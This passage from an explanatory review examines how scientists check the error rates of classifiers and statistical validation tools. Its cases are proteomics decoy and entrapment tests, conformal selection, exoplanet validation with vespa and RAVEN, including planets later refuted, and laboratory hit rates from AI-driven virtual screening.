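Freestone and colleagues tested Percolator on spectra from a known mixture of 18 proteins, measured in nine runs. They expanded the database with peptides that could not have been in the mixture and counted how many of these Percolator accepted. At error limits from 1% to 10%, the measured error was mostly above the limit. When they analysed each run separately, which left fewer repeated spectra, most of the excess disappeared.

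PeptideProphet, an older program that fits a statistical model to the scores, did worse. At a limit of 1%, its error reached 2.7% in the worst case, and 9.95% with the default filter of the software package scientists use to run it. Analysing the runs separately made its errors larger, so repeated spectra cannot fully explain them.

*How to Train a Postprocessor for Tandem Mass Spectrometry Proteomics Database Search* (Freestone, Käll and colleagues, 2025) describes a repaired version called Percolator-RESET, which randomly picks half of the decoys for training and hides the other half among the targets, so the classifier treats hidden decoys and targets alike. After training, it discards the training decoys, reveals the hidden ones and counts those above the cutoff. Each hidden decoy now represents two wrong targets, so the estimate becomes 2(D + 1)/T.

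*A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios* (Freestone, Noble and Keich, 2024) proves that this method works with any classifier. Even given all the information available to the classifier, each wrong match in the mixed group has at least a one-in-three chance of being a decoy. The method can also limit the chance that any particular list exceeds the chosen error rate, which is a stricter guarantee than FDR control.

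Percolator-RESET typically reports only slightly fewer peptides than the original Percolator. *FastSpel* used Percolator version 3.07.01 because it includes RESET. But the proof for RESET still assumes that wrong matches are to decoys at least as often as to targets. The method corrects the problem caused by training, but not errors that arise when decoys are poor imitations of wrong targets.

### Entrapment

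Decoy peptides are labelled as decoys within the tool, so a flaw in the tool can make it misuse them. An outside tester therefore needs separate false cases that the tool cannot identify as false. In an entrapment test, the tester adds peptides from another species, such as a plant, or shuffled versions of the real peptides, and labels them as ordinary targets. The tool returns a list with a stated error rate of, say, 1%, and the tester counts the entrapment peptides in it.

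Let N_E be the number of entrapment peptides on the list, N_T the number of original targets, and r the size of the entrapment database divided by the size of the original one. Every entrapment peptide on the list is an error. Wrong matches also land on original targets, and if they are spread evenly over both databases, there will be about 1/r of these hidden errors for each visible one. The estimated share of false entries is therefore

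N_E (1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E)

Wen and colleagues prove that, under an assumption like the equal-chance one, this is an upper bound on average. It tends to be too high because targets that really are in the sample cannot be errors. Without the 1/r, the formula counts only the visible errors, so it gives a lower bound:

N_E / (N_T + N_E)

Suppose a tool with a stated error of 1% reports 9,900 targets and 100 entrapment peptides, and the two databases are the same size, so r = 1. The lower bound is 100/10,000, or 1%, which matches the stated error, but the upper bound is 200/10,000, or 2%. With the same counts and an entrapment database five times as large, the upper bound would be only 1.2%.

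An upper bound below the stated error is evidence that the tool controls its errors, and a lower bound above it is evidence that the tool does not. If the stated error lies between the bounds, the test is inconclusive. Many developers took a low lower bound as proof of control, but it shows only that at least that share of the list is false.

Wen and colleagues examined 17 published tests and found only three that could validly show error control. Two of the three used the lower bound, a mistake that hardly mattered because their databases were at least five times the original size. Four other tests used the lower bound without databases that large. Eight used a different formula, (N_E/r)/N_T, which leaves the entrapment peptides out of the list. This formula measures the error in a cleaner list than the one the tool was supposed to control, so the estimate is usually too low.

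The upper bound can be too high to confirm that a sound tool works, so Wen and colleagues also devised a tighter one. They pair each target with its own shuffled entrapment peptide. An entrapment peptide on the list counts once if its target scored higher, since the target is probably real. It counts twice if the target missed the cutoff, because the reverse, a wrong target passing while its entrapment peptide misses, is equally likely. It counts three times if the target passed with a lower score, because the target is probably wrong too.

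They checked these formulas on the known mixture of 18 proteins by adding a much larger set of castor bean peptides to the original targets. Any castor bean peptide on the list had to be an error, so they could count nearly all the errors directly. Both upper bounds came very close to the direct count, while the formula used in eight of the published tests gave an estimate that was far too low.

### Three tools for data-independent acquisition

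A mass spectrometer can break up one peptide at a time or everything within a range of masses at once. The second method, data-independent acquisition, misses fewer peptides, but its spectra are harder to interpret because each contains fragments from many peptides.

Wen and colleagues tested three widely used programs for such data, each set to an error limit of 1%. DIA-NN scores matches with neural networks, EncyclopeDIA uses Percolator, and Spectronaut is a commercial program. The researchers ran DIA-NN and Spectronaut on ten datasets and EncyclopeDIA on four.

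| Program | List | Datasets with errors controlled | Inconclusive | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | Peptides | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| DIA-NN | Proteins | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Spectronaut | Peptides | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Spectronaut | Proteins | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | Peptides | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| EncyclopeDIA | Proteins | 0 | 0 | 4 |

None of the three consistently controlled its errors. Most of the inconclusive peptide results were close to the 1% limit, with bounds such as 0.7% and 1.3%. The protein lists were worse, and in one dataset between 6.7% and 9.1% of the proteins EncyclopeDIA reported were false. DIA-NN and Spectronaut had particular trouble with data from single cells, which contain very little material. In those data, between 2.3% and 4.7% of DIA-NN's peptides were false, and its list was up to 48% longer than it would have been at a real error rate of 1%.

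A program that lets through too many errors also looks better in comparisons, because scientists often rank programs by how many proteins each one finds at a stated error rate of 1%.

Some researchers object that it is circular to use shuffled entrapment peptides to test a program that relies on shuffled decoys. If shuffled peptides imitate wrong matches poorly, the program and the test will have the same flaw. Wen and colleagues accept that the objection has some merit, but their lower bound requires only that the entrapment peptides are absent from the sample. The failures in the table are based mostly on the lower bound, so the objection applies mainly to tests that a program passes.

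Researchers have since begun to report entrapment results more carefully. *Carafe2 enables high quality in silico spectral library generation* gives both bounds, calculated with free software that Wen and colleagues released. *ProjDIA* reports the observed share of entrapment peptides separately from the estimate that includes 1/r. Both papers present new software, so they are evidence that testing has improved, not that the three programs have been fixed.

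### Conformal selection

Decoys and entrapment peptides are artificial. When scientists have real cases with known answers, they can use those to limit the errors in a list of discoveries. In 2023 the statisticians Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès published a method for this called conformal selection, which works with any model.

Suppose researchers have a trained classifier, n labelled cases that they did not use to train it, and m new cases. They compare each new case with the labelled ones and calculate

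p = (1 + number of false labelled cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few false cases score so high. If k new cases pass a cutoff and the weakest has the value p, about m × p of them should be false, so the estimated share of false entries is m × p / k. The researchers choose the cutoff that gives the longest list while keeping this share within their limit.

For example, there might be 999 labelled cases and 10,000 new ones. If four false labelled cases score above the cutoff, p is 5/1,000, and about 50 of the new cases that pass are expected to be false. If 500 pass, the estimated error is 10%.

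The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good. A poor one gives high scores to many false labelled cases, which raises p and shortens the list. With only 999 labelled cases, p cannot be lower than 1/1,000, so the estimated number of false entries among 10,000 new cases is never below ten. To keep false entries within a 1% limit, the list must then have at least 1,000 entries, or the method returns nothing.

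The guarantee requires the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. This is true if researchers label a random sample of all the cases, but usually false if they label the ones that are easiest to check or look most promising. Chemists, for instance, tend to test compounds that resemble earlier successes, so their labelled compounds differ from the ones they want to search. Jin and Candès have extended the method to give labelled cases different weights, but researchers then need to know how the labelled and new cases differ.

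In their paper on RESET, Freestone and colleagues explain why they could not simply use a related method that depends on exchangeability. A decoy sometimes outscores a target that really is in the sample, so the winning decoys are a mix of cases that wrong targets need not resemble. The equal-chance assumption requires only that each wrong match have the right odds of being a decoy, which is a weaker condition.

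### Secret signals and an empty box

Physicists plant signals to test people as well as software. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly moved the mirrors of their gravitational-wave detectors to imitate two massive objects merging. Search programs found the signal within minutes, and the collaborations alerted astronomers. They spent about six months on the analysis, estimated that noise would produce a signal that strong less than once in 7,000 years, and drafted a paper. In March 2011 their leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

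The programs in this test were not trained classifiers. The injection showed that the software and the teams could recognise a merger, but a single planted signal does not measure how often they would mistake noise for one. Physicists measure that by shifting one detector's data by more than the time a gravitational wave takes to travel between the sites. Any signal that then seems to appear in both detectors at once must be a coincidence, and they can repeat this with many different shifts.

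The LHC Olympics, a 2020 contest for programs that search for unexpected particles, gave teams three "black boxes", each with a million simulated collisions. The first contained 834 collisions that produced a new particle. The third contained a particle that decayed in two different ways, which made it hard to find for a search that looked for only one. The second contained no new particle, so a team that always claimed a discovery would be wrong about that box.

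The organisers also generated the second box's background with a different program from the one used for the practice data, so a classifier that had only learned quirks of the practice simulation might wrongly flag the change as new physics. Still, one empty box is a weak test, because a method that raises a false alarm 20% of the time would pass it four times out of five.

### RAVEN on simulated and real candidates

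The planet software RAVEN was tested on simulated cases and then on real ones. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues held back 10% of their training examples, nearly all of them simulated. In each of the eight comparisons between planets and one type of false positive, over 99% of the signals that scored above 0.9 were planets. These figures leave out RAVEN's priors, so they describe the classifiers, not the final probabilities.

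The team then ran the whole system on 1,361 real TESS candidates that astronomers had already classified as 705 planets, 630 false positives and 26 false alarms from noise or stellar variability. Among candidates with a RAVEN probability above 0.9, 97% were planets. At 0.99, 210 planets and five false positives passed, so about 2.3% were false, more than twice the 1% that astronomers allow. (One "false alarm" also passed, but it turned out to be a duplicate entry for a real planet.)

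All five false positives were eclipsing binaries that seemed to be 12 to 15 times as wide as Earth, well above RAVEN's size limit for validation. With that limit and two other exclusions, 68 planets and no false positives passed. This is encouraging, but zero errors in 68 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The exclusions also left only 23 false candidates that could have passed by mistake.

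The real candidates had other limitations as test cases. Some were listed as planets only because vespa or TRICERATOPS had given them a high probability of being planets, so RAVEN's agreement on those is not independent evidence. The archive also counts brown dwarfs as planets, and the RAVEN team had not simulated any. If RAVEN classified a brown dwarf as a planet, the simulated test could not reveal the error, and the test on real candidates would count it as correct.

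Missing examples also caused errors in the other direction. RAVEN gave 134 of the 705 real planets a probability below 0.5, and half of those 134 seemed to be more than 16 times as wide as Earth. The simulations only included planets up to that size, so testing on held-out simulations did not reveal this weakness.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted cases reveal only the kinds of error they were designed to test for. Shuffled peptides cannot show whether a classifier confuses related proteins. Tests on simulated stars and planets cannot expose a mistake in the simulation, and neither could ATLAS's checks on simulated collisions.

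An extreme example is a classifier that predicts which stars have an undiscovered Earth-like planet. Davoult, Eltschinger and Alibert (2025), in *Earth-like planet predictor*, trained random forests on planetary systems from the Bern model, a simulation of how planets form. They could not train on real systems because only 24 known ones had an Earth-like planet, even under a broad definition of 0.5 to 3 Earth masses and temperatures from about −113 to 237 °C.

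The forests used the arrangement of a system's detectable planets and the mass and orbital period of the innermost one. The team held back 20% of the simulated systems and tested the forests on those. Of the systems for which at least 90% of the trees voted yes, up to 99% had an Earth-like planet.

Even within the simulation, that figure depends on how common such planets are. In the test set for Sun-like stars, 75% of the systems had an Earth-like planet, so a program that always answered yes would have been right 75% of the time. The classifier accepted 82% of the systems with such a planet and 1.7% of those without, a likelihood ratio of about 47. If only 10% of real systems had one, about 84% of the systems the classifier accepted would have one, and if only 1% did, about a third would. These estimates assume that real systems otherwise look like simulated ones.

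The Bern model is known to produce at least 1.7 times too many planets per system, put them too close to their stars, and too often give neighbouring planets orbital periods in simple ratios. Davoult and colleagues argue that the model reproduces the overall arrangement of systems better than the details of individual planets, and that the classifier depends mostly on the arrangement.

They applied the classifier to 1,567 real systems and, after removing binary stars, were left with 44 likely hosts of an Earth-like planet. Eighteen of these systems are around the smallest type of star in the study, for which the classifier had made only 17 positive predictions in the test, 16 of them correct. The team also calculated that 42 of the 44 systems would remain stable with an Earth-like planet added, so they have room for one, but this is much weaker than evidence that one exists.

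One of the 44, HIP 41378, also has four planets whose masses astronomers had not measured, so the classifier ignored them. Davoult and colleagues state that the classifier would not have selected the system if those masses had been known. The simulation gives the mass of every planet, so the test never included such gaps.

Space Daily's *An AI model trained on tens of thousands of simulated planetary systems* (2026) reported in August that the 99% figure was still untested on real systems. Davoult and colleagues do not claim to have discovered 44 planets. They recommend that astronomers observe these systems first, and would take the planets' absence as a sign that the Bern model gets the arrangement of real systems wrong.

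## Later checks on planets accepted by probability

Astronomers can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant in test data by observing accepted planets again with a different instrument or by re-examining the original data. Four teams did this for accepted planets from Kepler and its second mission, K2, and found that 15 were not planets. Earlier teams had accepted at least 14 of the 15 using vespa, an explicit model, so these results are direct evidence about that older method but only indirect evidence about trained classifiers.

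| Supposed planets | What caused the dips | How astronomers found out |
|---|---|---|
| K2-51 b, K2-67 b, K2-76 b | Small stars orbiting the target star | Speed of the target star |
| K2-78 b, K2-82 b, K2-92 b | Eclipsing binaries near the target star | Closer analysis of the K2 data |
| Eight Kepler planets | Small stars and brown dwarfs orbiting the target star | Speed of the target star |
| K2-256 b | An eclipsing binary 78.5 arcseconds away | Gaia's list of binary stars |

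### Three giant planets that were small stars

*197 Candidates and 104 Validated Planets in K2's First Five Fields* (2016) used vespa to accept the six planets in the first two rows. Three of them seemed to be giant planets at a moderate distance from their stars. *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars* (Shporer, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured the masses of these three as part of a campaign to weigh such planets.

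The team took between 7 and 13 spectra of each star. K2-51 swings back and forth at 12.5 kilometres per second, whereas a planet of Jupiter's mass on the same orbit would move it at less than 0.1 kilometres per second. The companions of K2-51, K2-67 and K2-76 have 0.146, 0.161 and 0.094 times the Sun's mass, so all three companions are stars. The 2016 paper had put the chance of a false positive at about 0.1% for the first two and about 0.01% for the third.

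For K2-51 and K2-67, the main mistake was in the size of the host star, which the 2016 analysis underestimated by 20% in both cases. A dip in starlight gives the size of the orbiting object only relative to its star, so the companions also came out too small, by 30% and 20%, and looked like planets. Shporer and colleagues traced the mistake to poor brightness measurements with understated uncertainties. A routine check of the fit would have shown that the model of each star disagreed with some of the data used to fit it.

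K2-67 also had a second, shallower eclipse, which would have identified the companion as a star. The earlier team had looked for one throughout the orbit but assumed it would last as long as the main dip. On this elongated orbit, the second eclipse lasts 1.69 times as long, which may be why they missed it.

Mistaking K2-76's companion for a planet is harder to blame on carelessness. The companion is a star 99 times as massive as Jupiter but slightly smaller, so nobody could have recognised it as a star from its size. The orbital period in the 2016 paper was also twice the true one, which may have affected the probability calculation.

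### Eclipses from neighbouring stars

The next three errors involved supposed small planets, between 1.4 and 2.6 times as wide as Earth. Cabrera, Barros and colleagues (2017), in *Disproval of the validated planets K2-78b, K2-82b, and K2-92b*, re-examined the K2 data and traced the dips to eclipsing binaries near the target stars. The binaries lay outside the sharp images that the earlier team had taken of the targets, but inside the larger area over which K2 added up the light. vespa had calculated a low probability of a blend on the assumption that those images had ruled out most possible neighbours.

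In a more extreme case, John Livingston and colleagues used vespa in 2018 to validate K2-256 b as a planet 2.6 times as wide as Earth. Tarrants and Mendes (2023), in *Refutation of K2-256b and Rejection of 130 Unconfirmed Transiting Planet Candidates*, compared lists of planets and candidates with the binary stars that the Gaia satellite had found from their changing speeds. The idea came from users of a free space simulator, who had noticed that some new candidates coincided with known eclipsing binaries.

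One of Gaia's binaries is about 60 times as bright as K2-256 and lies some 20 Kepler pixels away. Its period matches that of the supposed planet to within about 0.03%. The predicted time of eclipse was off by about a day, one and a half times its stated uncertainty, so the timing matches only roughly. But K2's own data on the binary show clear eclipses at the same period. Tarrants and Mendes conclude that a little of the binary's light leaked into the measurement of K2-256. The binary's second eclipse was too faint to show up in that measurement, so comparing alternate dips did not reveal the binary.

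Before validating a planet, astronomers can check for such leaks by comparing its period with those of all known eclipsing binaries in the field. Mayo, Vanderburg and colleagues (2018), in *275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars*, did this and rejected a candidate whose dips came from a binary about 2,000 arcseconds away, more than the width of the full Moon. The binary's signal had leaked along a column of the detector.

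### Eight false planets in a survey of Kepler stars

APOGEE, a spectrograph in New Mexico, can measure up to 300 stars at once, while a conventional spectrograph measures one. Astronomers used it to observe the stars of about 1,600 Kepler signals. They typically observed each star 19 times over almost two years. The NASA archive listed 714 of the signals as confirmed planets.

In *Characterization of low-mass companions to Kepler objects of interest observed with APOGEE-N* (2023), Cañas, Bender and colleagues studied 28 of the systems in detail and found that eight supposed planets were small stars or brown dwarfs. Kepler-494 b has 37 times Jupiter's mass, and Kepler-807 b about 78 times. Morton and colleagues had validated seven of the eight as planets in their large vespa study.

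That study predates Gaia's distance measurements and may have underestimated the sizes of many stars. Cañas and colleagues point out that the Kepler field contains many stars that have begun to swell with age. More accurate stellar sizes would not have solved the whole problem, because brown dwarfs and giant planets overlap in size and vespa cannot tell them apart.

### Whether the record breaks the promised 1%

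Each of Morton and colleagues' 1,284 new planets had a probability of less than 1% of being false, so fewer than 13 should be false (1,284 × 0.01 = 12.84). The seven known errors are 0.5% of the list, which is within this limit. But many of the individual probabilities are far below 1%, so 13 is a loose upper limit.

Seven is also only the number that one survey found. The eight APOGEE errors are 1.1% of the 714 confirmed planets in the survey, but this is not an error rate either. Cañas and colleagues chose their 28 systems because the data pointed to a low-mass companion, and they did not set out to test the other planets. APOGEE can detect a star or brown dwarf pulling on the target, but if the target's speed is steady, the dips could still come from a background binary or from noise.

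Follow-up of giant planets is also biased because giants are both the easiest planets to weigh and the most likely to be false. Tarrants and Mendes cite a 2012 survey in which about 35% of Kepler's unvalidated candidates for giant planets close to their stars were false. If 100 of the 1,284 validated planets were giants and seven of those were false, the error rate among giants would be 7%. The overall rate would be 0.5% if all the smaller planets were real, but 7%, or about 90 false planets, if they were as unreliable as the giants. Weighing more giants would not show which of these overall rates is correct.

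The evidence is firmer for the K2 list of 104 planets, which exceeded its 1% error limit. At that rate it should contain about one error, but astronomers have found six, or 5.8%. Nobody has tested all 104, so this is a minimum, however the follow-up teams chose their targets. If the error rate were 1% and the errors were independent, a list this long would contain six or more errors less than once in a thousand times. The list can't fairly be treated as typical, though, because it stands out for the errors people found in it.

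A stricter limit would not have prevented most of these errors. The list gives false-positive probabilities of 0.059% for K2-82 b and 0.12% for K2-92 b. *Validation of small Kepler transiting planet candidates* (2017) explains that BLENDER, an older and slower explicit model, requires less than 0.27%. K2-82 b and K2-92 b would have met that limit, and so would the three small stars. Mayo and colleagues required less than 0.1%, which K2-76 b and K2-82 b would still have met. The calculations went wrong because their inputs were wrong, such as the size of a star or the area that an image covered.

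### Kepler-452b and instrument noise

Kepler-452b raised a different problem, because astronomers have neither confirmed nor refuted it. In 2015 Jon Jenkins and colleagues announced it as a planet 1.6 times as wide as Earth that orbits a Sun-like star every 385 days. They validated it with BLENDER, which compared how well a planet and various arrangements of eclipsing stars could explain the dips in the star's light. Each dip is only about 0.02% deep, and Kepler's four years of data contain very few of them.

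In 2018 Fergal Mullally and colleagues argued that the calculation used to accept Kepler-452b as a planet had left out the most important alternative, instrument noise. Noise produces many more periodic signals in Kepler's data than planets do, and when a signal is weak it is probably impossible to tell the two apart with confidence. Mullally's team concluded that nobody could rule out noise with 99% confidence, so Kepler-452b should become a candidate again.

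The argument is about base rates. Suppose eclipsing stars account for 0.2% of signals like this one and noise for 5%. A calculation that considers only stars and planets gives a probability of about 99.8% that the signal is a planet, and adding noise lowers this to about 95%. More detailed modelling of the stars would not help, because the difference comes from noise.

Christopher Burke and colleagues re-examined small planets with long orbits in 2019, using the noise rates from Kepler's final catalogue. They agreed that Kepler-452b fell below 99% and found that Kepler-186f, which belongs to a system of five planets, did too. Another five planets might fall below 99%, depending on small choices in how the data were processed. The team did not show that any of these planets was false. They wrote that astronomers would need to detect the same dips with another telescope or measure the star's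 motion to settle the matter.

To account for the problem, Armstrong and colleagues included noise signals in their classifier's training set and validated only signals with a strength of at least 10.5, well above the search's threshold of 7.1. By Burke's estimates, noise at that strength is less than a thousandth as common as planets. RAVEN has no such estimate of how common noise is, the figure that decided the case of Kepler-452b.

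### A classifier and vespa on the same signals

In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and colleagues compared their Gaussian process classifier with updated vespa results for thousands of Kepler signals. The two methods agreed on whether a planet or a false positive was more likely for 73% of the signals. Where both gave intermediate probabilities, the two probabilities were unrelated.

Some of the disagreements were extreme. The classifier rated 399 signals at most 1% likely to be planets, while vespa rated them at most 1% likely to be false positives. The Kepler archive labelled 375 of them as false positives. The classifier rated another 31 signals at least 99% likely to be planets, while vespa rated them at least 99% likely to be false positives. The archive listed 24 of those as confirmed planets.

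The labels seem to settle both disputes in the classifier's favour, but the comparison was not neutral, because the team had trained the classifier on labels from the same archive, using much of the information that astronomers had used to assign them. Each signal was scored by a version of the classifier that had not trained on it, so memorised answers cannot explain the result. But a classifier trained to reproduce the archive's decisions will still tend to agree with the archive on new signals.

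The count of 399 also overstates how many false planets vespa would have added to the catalogue. The team examined some of these signals in detail and found obvious stellar eclipses, dips that came from the wrong position and periods that matched known binaries. Astronomers normally discard such signals before using vespa to validate a planet. Still, the comparison shows that vespa could assign a planet a very high probability even when other evidence plainly contradicted it.

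Eighty-three new signals met all of the classifier's criteria, but the team held back 33 of them because vespa did not also accept them. The paper prints a sample of these 33, and most of the disagreements in it were mild, with vespa giving false-positive probabilities between 1.2% and 19%. One signal missed the limit at 1.21%, while an announced planet, Kepler-598c, passed at 0.989%.

The paper strongly advises against validating planets with any single method of this kind. The Warwick group did not require a second program's agreement for the 118 planets it announced in 2026, although RAVEN combines two types of classifier. *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation* later validated six of these planets again with TRICERATOPS. This provides some support, but that paper's list of recovered planets includes only those that passed, so it gives no success rate.

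The classifier also gave nine second eclipses scores above 0.99 as planets. They passed the team's other checks and were excluded only because the team required signals to be on Kepler's official list of candidates. Kepler's software had removed the main eclipses before measuring what was left, so the measurements closely resembled those of a planet. As with vespa and the K2 stars, the confident result came from bad inputs.

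### Labels inherited from vespa

Label circularity is a particular problem here because the classifier was meant to be an independent check on vespa but was trained partly on planets that vespa had validated. It could therefore have learned to accept the same kinds of false positive that vespa accepts, and a test on held-out examples would not reveal this. Label circularity also affects the clinical databases used to test gene predictors.

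The team found two wrong labels in their training set. The archive listed KOI-2708.01 and KOI-697.01 as confirmed planets, but the classifier gave each less than a 1% chance of being one. KOI-2708.01 had the same period as another source, and experts had earlier certified it as a false positive. The dips of KOI-697.01 came from a background star. The classifier also gave KOI-3226.01 more than a 99% chance of being a planet, though the archive listed it as a false positive, and the team suggested that this label may need rechecking.

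A classifier can still classify a mislabelled signal correctly when many similar signals have correct labels, but not when astronomers have mislabelled most signals of that kind. Brown dwarfs are probably one such kind, because vespa validates them as planets. The false planets that Cañas and colleagues identified in 2023 were probably among the 2,274 signals labelled as planets in the 2020 training set.

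The classifier can be checked against independent measurements from an earlier survey by Alexandre Santerne and colleagues, who used spectra to determine what some of Kepler's giant candidates really were. It gave 44 planets an average probability of 0.71 of being a planet and 48 eclipsing binaries an average of 0.17, so it separated the two fairly well. But it gave three brown dwarfs an average of 0.91, higher than the real planets. This would not have led to a false validation, because the brown dwarfs were still well below the 0.99 threshold, but the classifier clearly had not learned to recognise them.

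RAVEN is trained on simulated examples, which removes most of this circularity. Its size limit for validated planets would also have excluded all three small stars in the K2 list.

### The end of vespa and the role of sharp images

In 2023 Timothy Morton, who wrote vespa, and two colleagues recommended that astronomers stop using the program, which nobody was maintaining any longer. They pointed users to newer software such as TRICERATOPS. The recommendation did not withdraw the planets that vespa had already validated.

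TRICERATOPS explicitly models the known stars around a target, which addresses one cause of the K2 errors, but its results still depend heavily on additional observations. *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation* repeated the calculation for 68 planets that the program had validated with the help of a high-resolution image, this time without the image, and 49 of them no longer passed.

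| Planet's width | Validated with an image | Fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.7 Earths | 22 | 22 (100%) |
| 1.7 to 4 Earths | 40 | 25 (63%) |
| More than 4 Earths | 6 | 2 (33%) |

All 49 dropped to "possible planet" and none became a likely false positive, so the images had moved them from probable planets to accepted ones.

The images helped almost entirely by ruling out a companion star orbiting the target. The alternative they most often removed was a planet passing in front of such a companion. Whether that is a false positive depends on the definition. Morton and colleagues would have counted it as a planet with the wrong size, so many of the 49 might have passed by their definition without an image.

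A sharp image would not have revealed most of the errors in the first table, because it cannot separate a small star from the star it closely orbits and does not cover a binary 78.5 arcseconds away. Finding those errors took spectra or a search of a much wider area of sky.

### How archives record a refuted planet

The NASA Exoplanet Archive can flag a planet as controversial if published work has questioned it, and its table of K2 signals includes the label "refuted". A change in a planet's status usually starts with a publication. The updated vespa probabilities that Armstrong and colleagues used were in the archive in 2020, but they had not changed any planet's official status because nobody had published a paper on them. KOI-2708.01 likewise kept its "confirmed" label after experts had certified it as a false positive.

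K2 numbers are reserved for stars with planets, so Shporer and colleagues went back to catalogue numbers for their three stars. Older papers and training sets still contain the planet names, which can cause confusion. Anyone who trains a new classifier on a saved copy of the archive will copy its old mistakes unless they check for later refutations.

### What to expect for planets certified by classifiers

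The three lists of planets validated with trained classifiers (50, 301 and 118) add up to 469 planets. If the probabilities are right, at most about five of these are false. Many orbit stars too faint for a mass measurement, and the TESS planets are all small, so their masses are harder to measure than those of the giants, where most of vespa's errors were found.

Even a much higher error rate could therefore go unnoticed for years. If 5% of the 469 were false, there would be about 23 errors, and astronomers who could test only one planet in 20 would expect to find about one of them. A few years without a refutation would be almost as likely at an error rate of 3% as at 1%. Measuring a random sample would be much more informative than waiting for errors to turn up, but the sample would have to be large. Even if a sample of 100 planets contained no errors, the true rate could still be as high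 as about 3%.

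## Laboratory tests of compounds picked by a model

A chemist who uses a classifier to look for a new drug can usually check a prediction within weeks by buying or making the compound and testing it. Most of the compounds a model picks fail these tests. Drug regulators still accept predictions in place of a test for one purpose, which is to rule out that an impurity in a medicine damages DNA.

### From millions of compounds to a few dozen

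Most drugs work by binding to a particular protein and changing what it does. To find a compound that binds, companies have traditionally used high-throughput screening, in which robots test very large collections of compounds against the protein. In virtual screening, a program scores the compounds first, and chemists test only some of those with the best scores. The collection can then include billions of compounds that nobody has made yet.

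Some of these programs are trained neural networks. Others use docking, an explicit model that fits a compound into a pocket of the protein and estimates how tightly it would bind. Many searches combine the two.

*AI-based discovery and cryoEM structural elucidation of a KATP channel pharmacochaperone* describes a typical search for a compound that binds to a potassium channel. The team began with about 2.5 million compounds that a supplier had in stock. They removed those that were likely to give misleading test results or closely resembled known binders. AtomNet, a neural network, then scored the rest in several positions inside the protein. The team grouped the 30,000 highest-scoring compounds by structure to avoid testing dozens of near-copies.

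Researchers then run an assay, a laboratory test that measures whether a compound binds to its target or has the intended effect. The assay is often blind. In *Identification of compounds that repress DUX4 expression in facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy*, the laboratory received 72 high-scoring compounds and two samples of plain solvent, all under anonymous codes.

### What counts as a hit

A hit is a compound that shows the wanted activity in an assay. Chemists don't trust a single positive result, so they first repeat the assay at several concentrations. A real effect should grow with the dose, and the curve of effect against dose gives the compound's strength, usually as the concentration that produces half the maximum effect. Early hits often need micromolar concentrations, while good drugs often work at nanomolar ones, a thousand times lower.

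Next, chemists use a second assay based on a different physical effect. If the first detects binding through a change in fluorescence, a compound that glows on its own can give a false positive. Surface plasmon resonance detects molecules attaching to a coated chip, so the glow would not affect it. The second assay is an independent check, like measuring a planet's mass.

Chemists also check that the sample is pure, because a contaminant may be causing the effect, and that the compound has not formed clumps, which can trap proteins and make a useless compound look like a good inhibitor. Light scattering can detect clumps, and adding a little detergent often breaks them up. Finally, chemists may test the compound on an unrelated protein and try close chemical relatives, some of which should also work if the effect is real.

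### AtomNet on 318 targets

AtomNet's developer, Atomwise, and hundreds of academic partners ran the largest published test of virtual screening. *AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (Wallach, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) reports 22 searches for Atomwise's own projects and 296 for academic laboratories. An algorithm made the final selection in every search, so chemists could not improve the list by hand.

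For its own projects, the company scored about 16 billion compounds and tested an average of 440 per target. On average, 8.8% were active at a single dose and 6.7% were still active when the laboratories repeated the assay at several doses. The rate was 34% for one target but about 1% or less for eight of the 22 targets, including two with no confirmed hits.

The academic laboratories tested about 85 compounds each, at a single dose. They found at least one hit for 215 of the 296 targets, and 5.5% of all the compounds tested were active. The paper also gives a rate of 7.6%, but this leaves out the 81 searches that found no hits, so 5.5% is the fairer figure.

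In 49 of the successful academic projects, the same staff retested the hits in the same assay at several doses and confirmed only 51% of them. If those projects were typical, the confirmed hit rate across all the academic searches would be about 2.8%. Repeating an assay removes random errors, but a compound that interferes with the assay can produce a false hit both times.

For 70% of the academic targets, AtomNet's training data contained no active compound for that protein or a close relative. The hit rate for those targets was 5.3%, compared with 6.1% for the others. The similar rates suggest that the network was not just reproducing known drugs, and Wallach and colleagues take them as evidence that it works on unfamiliar proteins. But false hits would also be equally common for familiar and unfamiliar proteins, so the comparison would be more convincing if it included only confirmed hits.

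### A fifty-fold gain and 95 failures

Suppose 0.1% of the compounds in a catalogue are active, and 5% of a model's picks are. The model has raised the hit rate fifty-fold, an increase chemists call enrichment. A team that tests 100 of the model's picks can expect five hits and 95 failures. It would have to test about 5,000 random compounds to find as many hits.

The model raised a compound's odds from 1:999 to 1:19, a likelihood ratio of about 53. The ratio would have to be about 99,000 to give a compound the 99% probability that astronomers require for a planet. A model can therefore be extremely useful for choosing which compounds to test and still be nowhere near good enough to replace the test.

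It is unclear how much AtomNet improves on random selection, because the laboratories that tested its picks did not also test randomly chosen compounds. Its 5.5% hit rate is at least 36 times the rates of 0.001% to 0.151% that Wallach and colleagues cite for high-throughput screening, but those rates come from other laboratories, which tested other compounds and used other definitions of a hit.

### The CACHE contests

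A developer who tests its own model can choose the targets and decide what counts as success. In the CACHE challenges (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments), the organisers choose a protein and teams send in lists of compounds. The organisers buy the compounds and test them all in the same way. They had run six challenges by 2025, according to *Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization for the Leucine-Rich Repeat Kinase 2 WDR Domain*.

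*CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports on a search for compounds that bind to part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Twenty-three teams picked 1,739 compounds. In a fluorescence assay, 302 were active or gave unclear results. After a short test at three doses, 166 went on to surface plasmon resonance, which confirmed 28, or 1.6% of the original picks. At this stage, 14 of the 23 teams had no confirmed compound.

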